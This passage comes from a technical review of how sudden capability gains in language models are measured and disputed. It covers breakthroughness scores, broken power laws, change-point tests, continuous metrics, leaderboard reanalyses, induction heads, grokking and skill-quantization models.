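| 0.0200, 0.0201, 0.0202, 0.0203, 0.0303 | 2.1 | 103 |

For scores that never fall over $n$ steps, linearity ranges from $\sqrt{n}$, when all the gain comes in one step, to $n$, when the scores rise evenly. Breakthroughness has no upper limit. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness include detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and modified arithmetic.

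Leaving out one small model halves the breakthroughness of the first row, although the jump is unchanged. The formula also doesn't include model size, so the first row gets 37 whether the last model is twice or a hundred times as big as the fourth. If it were a hundred times as big, the score would have risen by only about 8 points per doubling of model size.

Breakthroughness also increases when most models score near chance, because the median step is then close to zero. The fourth row has nearly the same jump as the first but a breakthroughness of 580. The total gain in the fifth row is only one percentage point, yet its breakthroughness is nearly three times that of the first row.

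When most models in a family score near chance, the typical step between them is mostly noise, so breakthroughness depends on the number of questions in the test. Two models that guess on four-option questions typically differ by about 4 percentage points on a 100-question test and about 0.4 on a 10,000-question test. If the largest model gets 80 percent and most of the others are guessing, breakthroughness is roughly 13 on the short test and 130 on the long one. The same models would look ten times more emergent on the long test because it measures their scores more precisely.

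Schaeffer and colleagues themselves say that a high value "only suggests emergence". The value may also not be stable for a given model design. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that the same design could produce a breakthrough curve or a nearly linear one, depending on the random seed.

### Broken power laws

A fitted curve can take the model sizes into account. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several such lines with smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break, an error rate or other score $y$ depends on scale $x$ as

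$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

Here $a$ is the value that $y$ approaches at unlimited scale, $b$ sets the height of the curve, $c_0$ is the slope before the break and $c_1$ is the change in slope. The break is at scale $d$, and $f$ determines how gradual it is. If the models start at chance, $c_0$ is zero. Each further break adds another factor with its own $c$, $d$ and $f$.

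The parameter $f$ sets the width of the bend. Once we subtract $a$, the slope on logarithmic axes goes from 10 to 90 percent of the way to its new value while $x$ grows by a factor of $81^f$. With $f = 1$ the bend is spread over an 81-fold increase in scale, and with $f = 0.1$ over an increase of 55 percent. The change in slope, $c_1$, also matters, because a sharp bend can be trivial if the slope hardly changes. Caballero and colleagues note that the most extreme cases combine a large change in slope with a small $f$.

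Their own definition of emergence is much looser and covers any curve with at least one break. They say this includes practically every plot in their paper, even those of ordinary image classifiers. With enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so we learn little from finding a break until we know its width and size.

The formula also needs a lot of data, because it has six unknown constants with one break and nine with two. For four-digit addition, Caballero and colleagues trained small networks on between 144 and 1,008 examples, averaged more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, and found a break at about 415 examples. Training a large language model that many times would be too expensive for anyone. On some tasks, a curve fitted to seven of the eight published sizes of GPT-3 predicted the eighth, but on many others the results vary so much between runs that seven points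 are far too few.

Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks that best predicts the largest few models when those models are left out of the fit. This helps prevent adding breaks to fit noise, but it does not establish that a broken power law is the right shape. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, the broken power law had a smaller average error than a plain S-shaped logistic curve on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (5.2 points against 6.5), but a larger one on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (6.5 against 5.0). *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) adds that such fits usually return a single best curve, although any extrapolation from it is inherently uncertain.

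### Change-point tests

A change-point test divides a series into segments and checks whether the division improves the fit enough to justify the extra segments. A common method called PELT finds the cuts that minimise the variation within segments plus a fixed penalty for each cut. If variation is the sum of squared distances from each segment's mean, the scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.60 have a variation of 0.252 with no cut and 0.001 with a cut before the last model, a reduction of 0.251. For the even rise from 0.02 to 0.60, the best single cut reduces variation by 0.158.

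The result therefore depends on the penalty. At 0.1, PELT cuts both series once. At 0.2 it cuts only the one with the jump, and at 0.3 it cuts neither. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of ecological monitoring, recommends a penalty of $2\sigma^2 \ln n$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $n$ the number of observations. If our five scores are accurate to about one percentage point, this penalty is 0.0003. PELT would then cut the even rise at every step, because it detects changes of level and so treats a steady rise as a series of them.

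One remedy is to remove the trend first, as *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does before applying PELT. It also requires at least three observations in every segment, a sensible precaution that would rule out most published scaling plots. A family would need at least six models for PELT to find any change point, and PELT could not detect a jump that appears only at the largest model.

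Some methods have no penalty and look for as many breaks as the user specifies. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) tracked the monthly mix of topics in Reddit discussions about education. PELT found no break at any penalty tried, which suggests gradual drift. Two other methods were run with the number of breaks set from one to five, and they returned exactly that number each time.

Failing to find a change point in a short series is also weak evidence that none exists. In the simulations in *How Short Is Too Short?*, one standard criterion rarely found too many change points but often missed real ones in short series. A family of five or six models gives a very short series by the standard of those simulations.

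Change-point methods suit training curves better, because one run can have hundreds of checkpoints, but researchers locate the onset in different ways. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) mentions earlier work that used the steepest point of the curve or the first crossing of a threshold. It fits three straight segments instead and takes the joint between the first two as the onset. If a score is flat until step 1,000, climbs evenly until step 3,000 and then levels off, this method puts the onset at step 1,000, while a threshold set at half of the final gain puts it at step 2,000.

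Estimates of steepness can be unstable. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) reanalysed four published series of results from three families of open models. It treats its measure based on the maximum slope as exploratory because the measure changed with the structure of the checkpoints, the weighting and the removal of single models.

### Jumps in four out of four families

Another approach compares each model with the next size up and calls a large enough difference a jump. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for emotional support. A language model rated conversations from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including "emotional calibration", or how well the replies matched the user's tone and intensity of feeling. Before scoring, the researchers predicted that this quality would improve gradually with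 model size. They declared the prediction "definitively falsified" in all four model families they examined.

The evidence was mainly an effect size called Cliff's delta. To compute it, we pair every rating of the larger model with every rating of the smaller one and calculate

$$\delta = \frac{(\text{pairs where the larger model is ahead}) - (\text{pairs where it is behind})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

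The largest values between neighbouring sizes were 0.911 for Qwen3.5, 0.911 for Gemini 2.5, 0.610 for Claude 4.5 and 0.530 for GPT-5.4, all above a threshold of 0.5.

Cliff's delta measures how little two sets of ratings overlap, so a high value doesn't imply a jump. Suppose four models of increasing size get ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8 respectively in every conversation. The ratings rise evenly, yet delta is 1 at every step.

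The result also depends on how many model sizes a developer releases, because a steady improvement that counts as a jump between two sizes can count as gradual if there are more sizes between them. If ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a delta of 0.5 means that the two models' averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart. If another model's average is halfway between them, each of the smaller steps has a delta of only 0.26. Even if a steady rise has a delta of 0.911 overall, dividing it into three equal steps would put each step below the threshold.

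Huang and colleagues also fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to three Qwen models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For most of the qualities they rated, the line explained between 76 and 86 percent of the variation ($R^2$), and they took this imperfect fit as a sign of jumps. Three points cannot support that conclusion, because a jump and a levelling off can give almost the same $R^2$. If the logarithm of the score stays flat from 4 to 9 billion parameters and rises only between 9 and 27 billion, $R^2$ is 0.82. If 80 percent of the rise comes in the first step and the rest in the second, $R^2$ is 0.83.

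The paper's methods section had set a much stricter standard, under which strong emergence required agreement between a broken power law, PELT and a test for an elbow in a smooth curve. Huang and colleagues did not fit the broken power law because they judged that it needs at least five sizes. They disclose this and plan to add more sizes. (The law has six constants to estimate, so even five sizes would be too few unless one constant is known.) The reported figures also conflict. Another section lists steps that supposedly reach 0.5 on emotional calibration, but the values it gives include 0.371 for GPT-5.4 and 0.049 for Claude. For Qwen, it gives 0.715 for the step from 4 to 9 billion parameters. Another Qwen step was even larger, so the family had at least two big steps, as would be expected from a steady rise.

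The ratings are reasonable evidence that larger models in these families often did better at emotional calibration, but they do not show that the improvement was abrupt.

### Rescaling, finer observation and a change of axis

People who argue that a jump is only apparent may be rescaling the same score, measuring a finer-grained quantity, or changing the horizontal axis.

Rescaling applies a formula to existing scores. The five scores from 0.02 to 0.60 have a breakthroughness of 37. Taking their logarithms lowers it to about 7, while squaring them raises it to about 262. Squaring is a plausible choice because if a score is the chance of getting one question right, its square is the chance of getting two independent questions right.

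A continuous, strictly increasing rescaling $g$ can neither remove nor create a true jump. If the score jumps from $u$ to a higher value $v$ at some scale, the rescaled score jumps from $g(u)$ to $g(v)$, which is still higher. If the original curve is continuous, the rescaled curve is too. This guarantee is of limited use in practice because real data consist of finitely many points. For any rising list of scores, some continuous increasing rescaling makes the steps perfectly even, and another puts nearly all of the gain into any step we choose.

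The steepness of a curve is meaningful only if we have a reason to use a particular scale. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy adds only 0.9 percentage points but cuts errors tenfold. Plotting errors on a logarithmic scale makes sense for a company that pays for each error, but not for a student who needs 60 percent to pass an exam.

Rescaling cannot separate models that have the same score, such as three models that all get exactly zero. A finer quantity, such as the probability of the correct answer, can separate them because it contains information that the original score omits. It can reveal progress where the original score is flat, and it can remove a jump that a threshold created. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) bases a test on this, in which a discontinuity that remained in the continuous quantity after removing thresholds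 and rounding would be evidence of a genuine one. With real models, the best available evidence would be a steep rise that remains after the same steps.

The finer quantity should still track the ability being measured. Average loss per token tracks exact match poorly, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. If four tokens of a five-token answer have a loss of 0.05 and the fifth has a loss of 3, the average is 0.64. That corresponds to a typical probability of 53 percent per token, but the model gives the fifth token a probability of only 5 percent and will probably get it wrong. Zhao and colleagues instead record the largest loss on any token of each answer and average that over the test. This measure is continuous, because the largest of a fixed set of continuous quantities is continuous, and it reflects the requirement that every token be right. If the largest loss is below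 0.69, every correct token has a probability above one half, so a model that always picks its most likely token will produce the exact answer.

Changing the horizontal axis can mean rescaling the same variable or replacing it with a different one. Switching from a linear to a logarithmic axis only rescales the variable, but this can be enough to create the familiar flat stretch. For example, if accuracy after $x$ training examples is $x/(x + 1000)$, the curve is steepest at the start on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is nearly flat while $x$ is far below 1000.

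| Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

On a logarithmic axis, this curve looks flat, then rises slightly, then climbs steeply. On a linear axis, accuracy rises fastest at the start and slows from then on. Caballero and colleagues prove that several standard scaling formulas can never have an inflection point on linear axes, although at least one of them can on logarithmic axes. Rescaling or relabelling an axis never removes a true jump, so jumps that appear on both kinds of axis, as Wei found for GPT-3's arithmetic, are harder to dismiss.

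Replacing the variable is a bigger change, because it can reorder the models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plotted performance on 74 BIG-Bench tasks against training compute, training tokens, training steps and validation perplexity. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss per token, so a perplexity of 8 means a typical probability of one in eight for the correct token. On 12 tasks chosen for their linear pattern, accuracy rose gradually as perplexity fell. On 6 breakthrough tasks, it rose steeply once perplexity dropped below 8, and for the two largest models the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point. The steep rises therefore remained after the change of axis. Selecting the tasks by their patterns partly accounts for the contrast between the groups, but it does not explain why the options separated where accuracy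 rose.

### What a claim of sharpness should report

A reader can judge a claim that an ability appears sharply only if its authors report several things besides the plot:

1. The size of every model, and the range of scale within which most of the gain falls. "From 10 to 90 percent of the gain within a threefold increase in compute" is a claim that someone can check. If the whole rise falls between two neighbouring models, the gap between them is all we know about its width.
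2. The uncertainty of each score, including the variation between training runs where anyone has measured it.
3. The result with each model left out in turn.
4. How well a smooth curve with the same number of constants fits the data, and any penalty or threshold used, fixed before looking at the results.
5. The same outputs under a finer metric, and the same scores against at least one other measure of scale.
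6. How many tasks, metrics and model families the researchers searched to find the jump.

A claim of a sharp capability gain is stronger if the jump persists when the prompt is reworded and appears in separate subsets of the questions. It is stronger still if researchers can find a change inside the model that accounts for the jump.

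## Sharp gains that remain on continuous metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* provides the main evidence that some sudden gains remain under metrics that change continuously with the model's probabilities. If they do, all-or-nothing scoring does not produce every sudden gain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained their own models for the paper, so they could inspect the probabilities behind each answer and were not limited to the few model sizes that companies had released.

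### Scores plotted against loss

Du and colleagues used the same architecture, tokenization and mix of English and Chinese text for all their models. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, for roughly 200 in total. They also trained 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

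They then plotted scores on 12 tasks against pre-training loss, the average loss per token on the training text. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. When they plotted scores against compute instead, the models followed separate curves on most tasks.

On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the first checkpoints. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths word problems in English and in Chinese. On these, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical per-token probability of 11 percent. Three BIG-Bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list also had a loss threshold.

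Whether a model passed the threshold depended on the amount of training data as well as its size. Models with 6 billion parameters were still near chance on the four tasks after 250 billion training tokens, but the one trained on 3 trillion tokens passed it.

Scores climbed gradually after the tipping point. The curves therefore bend there rather than jump, which makes them better evidence of unpredictability than of sharpness.

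The flat stretch is less certain for GSM8K than for MMLU. On GSM8K the rank correlation between score and loss was −0.975, about as strong as on the reading test RACE, where scores rose from the start. A long flat stretch would have left many checkpoints' scores in no particular order and weakened the correlation, as seems to have happened on MMLU (−0.80). GSM8K scores may therefore have been rising slowly before the loss fell to 2.2.

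### Three metrics on the same exams

To test whether accuracy created the tipping point, Du and colleagues rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability the model gave to the correct choice. The other was the Brier score, which they computed for each question by adding up the squared errors over all the options:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)^2$$

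Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. Performance on all three metrics started to become better than guessing at about the same loss.

The Brier score had already been falling before that point, but it can fall without a model getting any better at identifying correct answers. Suppose a model answers A to every four-choice question with complete confidence, and A is correct for a quarter of them. It scores 0 on that quarter and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly across the choices, its Brier score halves to 0.75, but its average probability for the correct choice is still 0.25.

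Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear. They suspect that the published Brier scores were divided by the number of options, since the smallest model's score on one task would otherwise be implausibly good. Random guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If they are right about the division, the smaller models improved smoothly only towards the level of random guessing.

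However, a Brier score worse than guessing does not prove that a model has no skill at the task. Suppose a model puts 90 percent of its probability on one option every time and is right 40 percent of the time. Its overconfidence gives it a Brier score of about 1.05, even though its accuracy is well above chance. The case for MMLU is stronger because accuracy and the probability of the correct choice were also at chance.

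A small test size can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU either. The test has 14,042 questions, so the accuracy of a model that answers at random has a standard error of less than 0.4 percentage points. A model that always got 2 percent of the questions right and answered the rest at random would score 26.5 percent, about four standard errors above chance. C-Eval had only 1,346 questions, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the same model's score would be hard to tell from random answering there.

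Scores on RACE rose from the beginning, and its prompts have a similar format to MMLU's. This counts against the possibility that the models knew the MMLU material but had not learned how multiple-choice exams work. Du and colleagues think the results differ because MMLU is harder. RACE supplies an article that contains what the model needs, while MMLU requires knowledge from school, university and professional courses.

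### What the loss axis does to the curve

Du and colleagues define an emergent ability by loss instead of size. With scores rescaled so that guessing counts as 0, they write performance as

$$\text{score}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as the loss $L$ falls and $\eta$ (eta) is the threshold, about 2.2 in their experiments. If the amount of training text is fixed and the loss follows $L(N) = E + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, the ability appears at a model size of

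$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - E)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This explains how a threshold in loss could produce the onsets that Wei and colleagues had found when they plotted scores against size.

Like the definition by scale, this definition does not require a sharp rise, and it covers more than the four tasks. An untrained model that guesses among the 65,000 tokens of Du's vocabulary has a loss of about 11 and can't do anything, so every ability that a language model acquires has a threshold somewhere between that loss and the model's final loss. On the eight smooth tasks, the models had probably passed the threshold before the first checkpoint. MMLU and GSM8K differ from those tasks because their thresholds come later, at a lower loss.

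The choice of axis affects how steep the gain in accuracy looks. Suppose $E$ is 1.7, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and accuracy rises by 10 points for every 0.1 the loss falls below 2.2.

| Loss | Parameters, relative to the model at the threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.03 | 25% |
| 2.7 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 2.2 | 1 | 25% |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 35% |
| 2.0 | 5.5 | 45% |
| 1.9 | 21 | 55% |
| 1.8 | 214 | 65% |

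The climb takes up 29 percent of a loss axis that runs from 3.2 to 1.8, but 59 percent of a logarithmic parameter axis covering the same models. Plotting against loss therefore makes the flat part look longer and the rise look steeper. The curve starts to rise at the same model in both plots, so the change from flat to rising is not created by plotting against loss.

The equation sets the gain over chance to exactly zero above the threshold loss, but the data don't establish this. If the gain doubled each time the loss fell by 0.05, and had reached 8 points at a loss of 2.0, it would be half a point at 2.2 and a quarter of a point at 2.25. On a plot, this curve would also seem to rise above chance at about 2.2, even though it has no threshold.

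Loss is also a good measure only for comparing models trained on the same data. Du and colleagues acknowledge that tokenization and the training text both affect it, so the threshold of 2.2 does not apply to another developer's models. They found that loss predicted scores in two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, but they could not look for a threshold in either. The largest Pythia model was no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and the LLaMA developers had not released checkpoints.

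Berti and colleagues describe a case in which loss did not predict test scores. Elhady and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, either alone or with 20 percent English mixed in. The two versions ended with almost the same perplexity in the new language but differed by up to seven points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version without English showed no similar rise. It had lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

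The result shows that a low loss is not enough to produce an ability. Berti and colleagues' claim that it directly contradicts Du's thesis seems too strong. Du and colleagues claimed only that models with equal loss perform equally when trained on the same text, and these two versions were trained on different texts.

### Opposite trends that cancel

Average performance can stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions moves in opposite directions. Tung-Yu Wu and Pei-Yu Lo, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, grouped the questions within each task by difficulty, using ten groups for MMLU, and plotted each group's performance against scale. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, forming a U shape. Performance on easy questions followed an inverted U, rising to an early peak and then dipping, before finally rising again.

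The invented scores below show how this can produce a sudden gain on a four-option multiple-choice test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Model, by size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 2 | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| 3 | 28% | 22% | 25% |
| 4 | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 5 | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |

The first three models score near chance on the whole test, although the second has clearly learned something. The total score rises sharply only when scores on the easy questions stop falling and both groups of questions improve together.

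A larger model can do worse than a smaller one on hard exam questions, plausibly because these questions often include a tempting wrong answer. A model that guesses at random among four options picks that answer a quarter of the time, while one that has learned a little may pick it nearly always.

This could reconcile Du with Schaeffer. If the flat stretch comes from averaging over questions, a continuous metric does not remove it, because the average probability of the correct choice can stay at 0.25 while the probabilities for individual questions rise and fall. The models could have been changing gradually all along. Wei and colleagues found that Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7 billion parameters scored close to 25 percent in all four of MMLU's subject areas, so any cancelling must have happened within those areas, and dividing the benchmark by area would not have revealed it.

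Berti and colleagues note that the difficulty levels come from retrospective data. If Wu and Lo had sorted the questions by the same scores they plotted, the easy group would be above the hard one by construction. But sorting by average score would not by itself bend one curve up and the other down, so the shapes are still informative.

The explanation covers only some of the tipping points. Wu and Lo worked mainly with multiple-choice tests, where a score can fall below the guessing level. On GSM8K the model has to write out a number, and a guess is almost never right. When the total score is near zero, the model can't be scoring high enough on any group of questions to offset another, so cancelling can't explain a flat stretch there.

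### A threshold in the loss itself

Gu and colleagues, whose work is also in the survey by Berti and colleagues, found a transition in the loss on a particular kind of text. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large collection of web pages and measured how well models learned the facts. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. There was also a critical model size. Both transitions remained when the researchers used validation loss, a continuous measure calculated on text held out from training.

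They explain this with a model of limited memory. Suppose a network spends its capacity wherever each additional unit lowers the total loss most. A larger network has already learned the more useful patterns of the web, so its next unit of capacity gains less there. At some point the biographies become the better use. The critical share of biographies in the mix is then

$$r_{\text{thres}} \sim \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha + 1}}$$

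where $M$ is the model's size, $p$ is how often each fact appears within the biographies, and $\alpha$ is the exponent with which loss on web text falls as models grow. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, a model ten times larger needs only a twentieth of the share.

This is the clearest case here of a sharp gain that was not caused by the choice of metric, and there is an explanation for the threshold. But the design makes a sharp result more likely. If all the invented facts are about equally common, they become worth learning at about the same size. Real facts vary enormously in frequency, so their thresholds would be spread over a wide range of sizes, and a test covering many of them could still improve smoothly.

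### Thousands of leaderboard models

Most evidence for sudden gains comes from a few families of models, and these may be unusual. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, therefore analysed 1,186 models with 10 million to 180 billion parameters. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on the same tests. In a 2025 journal article, which Berti and colleagues describe, Sun and Wang added 4,569 models that had taken six harder tests.

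None of the twelve benchmarks showed the flat stretch and sharp rise that Wei and colleagues described. Scores changed continuously with model size and often went up and down in waves. The gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones. Scores fell on three of the harder tests.

However, combining results from different model families can hide jumps that occur in every family. Suppose ten families each jump from 25 to 65 percent, each at a different size, and these sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 100 billion parameters. The average over families then rises in steps of only 4 points, so the ability appears to develop gradually even though it jumps in all ten families.

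The statistical method probably does not prevent this. Sun and colleagues fitted generalised additive mixed models, which draw a smooth curve through the scores and treat architecture as a source of random variation. In their usual form, these models allow each architecture's curve to sit higher or lower than the others, but not to start rising at a different size. The fitted curve is continuous whatever the data look like, so its continuity is not evidence that the scores rise continuously, although a steep stretch could still have appeared.

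The sample has other limits as a test of scale. Of the 1,186 models, 63 percent were fine-tuned versions of existing models and only 13.5 percent, about 160, were plain pre-trained models. Fine-tuning changes a model's scores but not its number of parameters, so much of the variation at any given size is unrelated to size. Over half the models shared the Llama architecture, and only 2 percent had between 35 and 80 billion parameters. A dip among the largest models may be due more to who built them than to their scale.

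The reanalysis is good evidence that someone who picks a model from the leaderboard knowing only its size can't expect an ability to appear at a particular number of parameters. It is weak evidence about whether one family, trained in one way at increasing sizes, gains abilities abruptly. Testing that with the same data would require separate curves for each family's pre-trained models, and few families have enough sizes.

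### Jumps between successive flagship models

Comparisons of successive leading models have the opposite weakness, because they usually involve only two data points and models that differ in many ways. Berti and colleagues cite high scores from models released after the first studies of emergence, including 96.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K and 87.7 percent for OpenAI's o3 on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. They argue that such results may limit how far the earlier findings apply. Both figures are accuracies, and outsiders usually can't rescore them with a continuous metric because they would need the probabilities the model assigned.

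A large gain on a continuous metric would not by itself show that scale caused the gain. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 are also trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and they do more computation before answering. Such differences can matter a lot. In an older comparison, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters did better on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion, despite using less training compute. Du and colleagues attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering.

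Successive flagship models are therefore rarely suitable for a comparison of Rueger's kind, which requires that they differ only in scale. The gain from one model to the next can be real and important to users, but it has to be attributed to all the changes together.

### A 2026 review of the dispute

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. They point to sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations, and cite both Du and colleagues and Wu and Lo. (Tung-Yu Wu, one of the review's two core contributors, appears to be the Wu of Wu and Lo.)

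The first half of this verdict is hard to dispute, since rescoring has removed some jumps. The second half is well supported if it means that a late rise from chance can still appear on a continuous metric. It is less clear whether those rises are sharp, because scores in Du's experiments climbed gradually after the tipping point, and Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" broadly, for qualitative shifts that need not be discontinuous.

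They also leave open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms. An ability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it forms gradually, so even a perfectly measured curve of scores would not be enough to tell. Several of the studies they rely on follow a single training run, where researchers can watch both the behaviour and the mechanism change while the model's size and design stay fixed.

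## Abrupt learning within training and across random seeds

When a score jumps during a training run, researchers can check whether the jump recurs by repeating the run with a different seed, which changes the random starting weights and usually the order of the training text. These experiments give good evidence that some abilities appear suddenly even on continuous metrics. They also suggest that chance partly determines when an ability appears, and sometimes whether it appears at all.

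### Induction heads and grokking

The best-known case of abrupt learning in language models is the formation of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying. According to Barez and colleagues, Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, so a lower result means the model benefits more from the earlier text. Induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and in-context learning improved sharply in the same window, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. Whether this is abrupt depends on the axis, because the window would be a small part of a 300-billion-token run but doubles the amount of training.

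Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single layer could do work that normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. This is much better evidence than the timing alone that induction heads cause the improvement.

Grokking is late, sudden generalisation. On puzzles such as clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, a small network can get all its training examples right while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it starts to get the new ones right. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm such a network learns, which adds numbers using trigonometric identities. They also defined progress measures, numbers calculated from the network's internals that track how much of the algorithm is in place. The algorithm formed gradually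 while test accuracy stayed near chance, and accuracy jumped only when the algorithm was complete and the network lost its memorised answers.

Researchers usually derive a progress measure from the mechanism in the trained model and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, so it is more useful for explaining a jump than for predicting one. Grokking experiments also use far less data than language model training does and repeat it many more times. Barez and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the quantitative results of these experiments carry over to large-scale training.

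### How abrupt skills add up to a smooth loss

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues shows how learning in jumps can produce a smooth average loss. It assumes that a network learns discrete skills from most to least common, and that the share of tokens needing the $k$-th most common skill is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$.

If learning a skill lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the tokens that need it, a model with the first $n$ skills has an average loss of

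$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. The most common skill then applies to 61 percent of tokens, the second to 15 percent and the third to 7 percent. Suppose also that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from 2.3 to 0.1, which raises the probability of the correct token from about 10 to about 90 percent.

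| Skills learned | Average loss | Further drop from one more skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

Each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the distance between the loss and its floor of 0.1, as a power law requires. Learning the 33rd skill lowers the average loss by about 0.001, too little to see on a plot, but it greatly improves the model's predictions on the tokens that need that skill. The curve is much flatter in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, at which halving the distance to the floor takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

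The theory also explains why some tasks improve suddenly and others gradually. Performance jumps on a task that needs one skill, or several learned in close succession, and rises gradually on a task that needs many skills spread widely through the order of learning.

The sum shows that abrupt learning is compatible with a smooth loss, but not that language models learn this way. To look for the skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that called for similar changes to its parameters. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicts 1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many other theories. They say their riskiest assumption is probably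 that everything a model learns is discrete.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but proposes a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The loss then falls with the same exponent for steps as for parameters, whereas the quantization model predicts a smaller exponent for steps. If the exponent for parameters is 0.083, the exponent for steps would be 0.083 under the Domino model and 0.077 under the quantization model, and telling them apart would take very clean data.

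### Breakthroughs that the loss curve hides

If most tokens draw on several skills, even the loss on a single token can look smooth. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate the skills with a method called POLCA. It estimates how much of the change in a token's loss comes from the network's parameters moving along each of several chosen directions. It then groups tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

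One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter network that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1, since at most 51 percent of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, one group reached 97 percent. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups of tokens that shared a grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

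The method identified carrying without being given any information about it, which is a real success, but it is less clear how abrupt the learning was. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a point, even a gradual one. They report that 36 percent of the POLCA groups had breakthroughs after the overall loss had flattened, but this counts every group whose fastest change came late, whether or not that change was sharp. Movement along one direction can also lower a token's loss while movement along another raises it, so a sudden change along one direction need not make the model suddenly better at anything.

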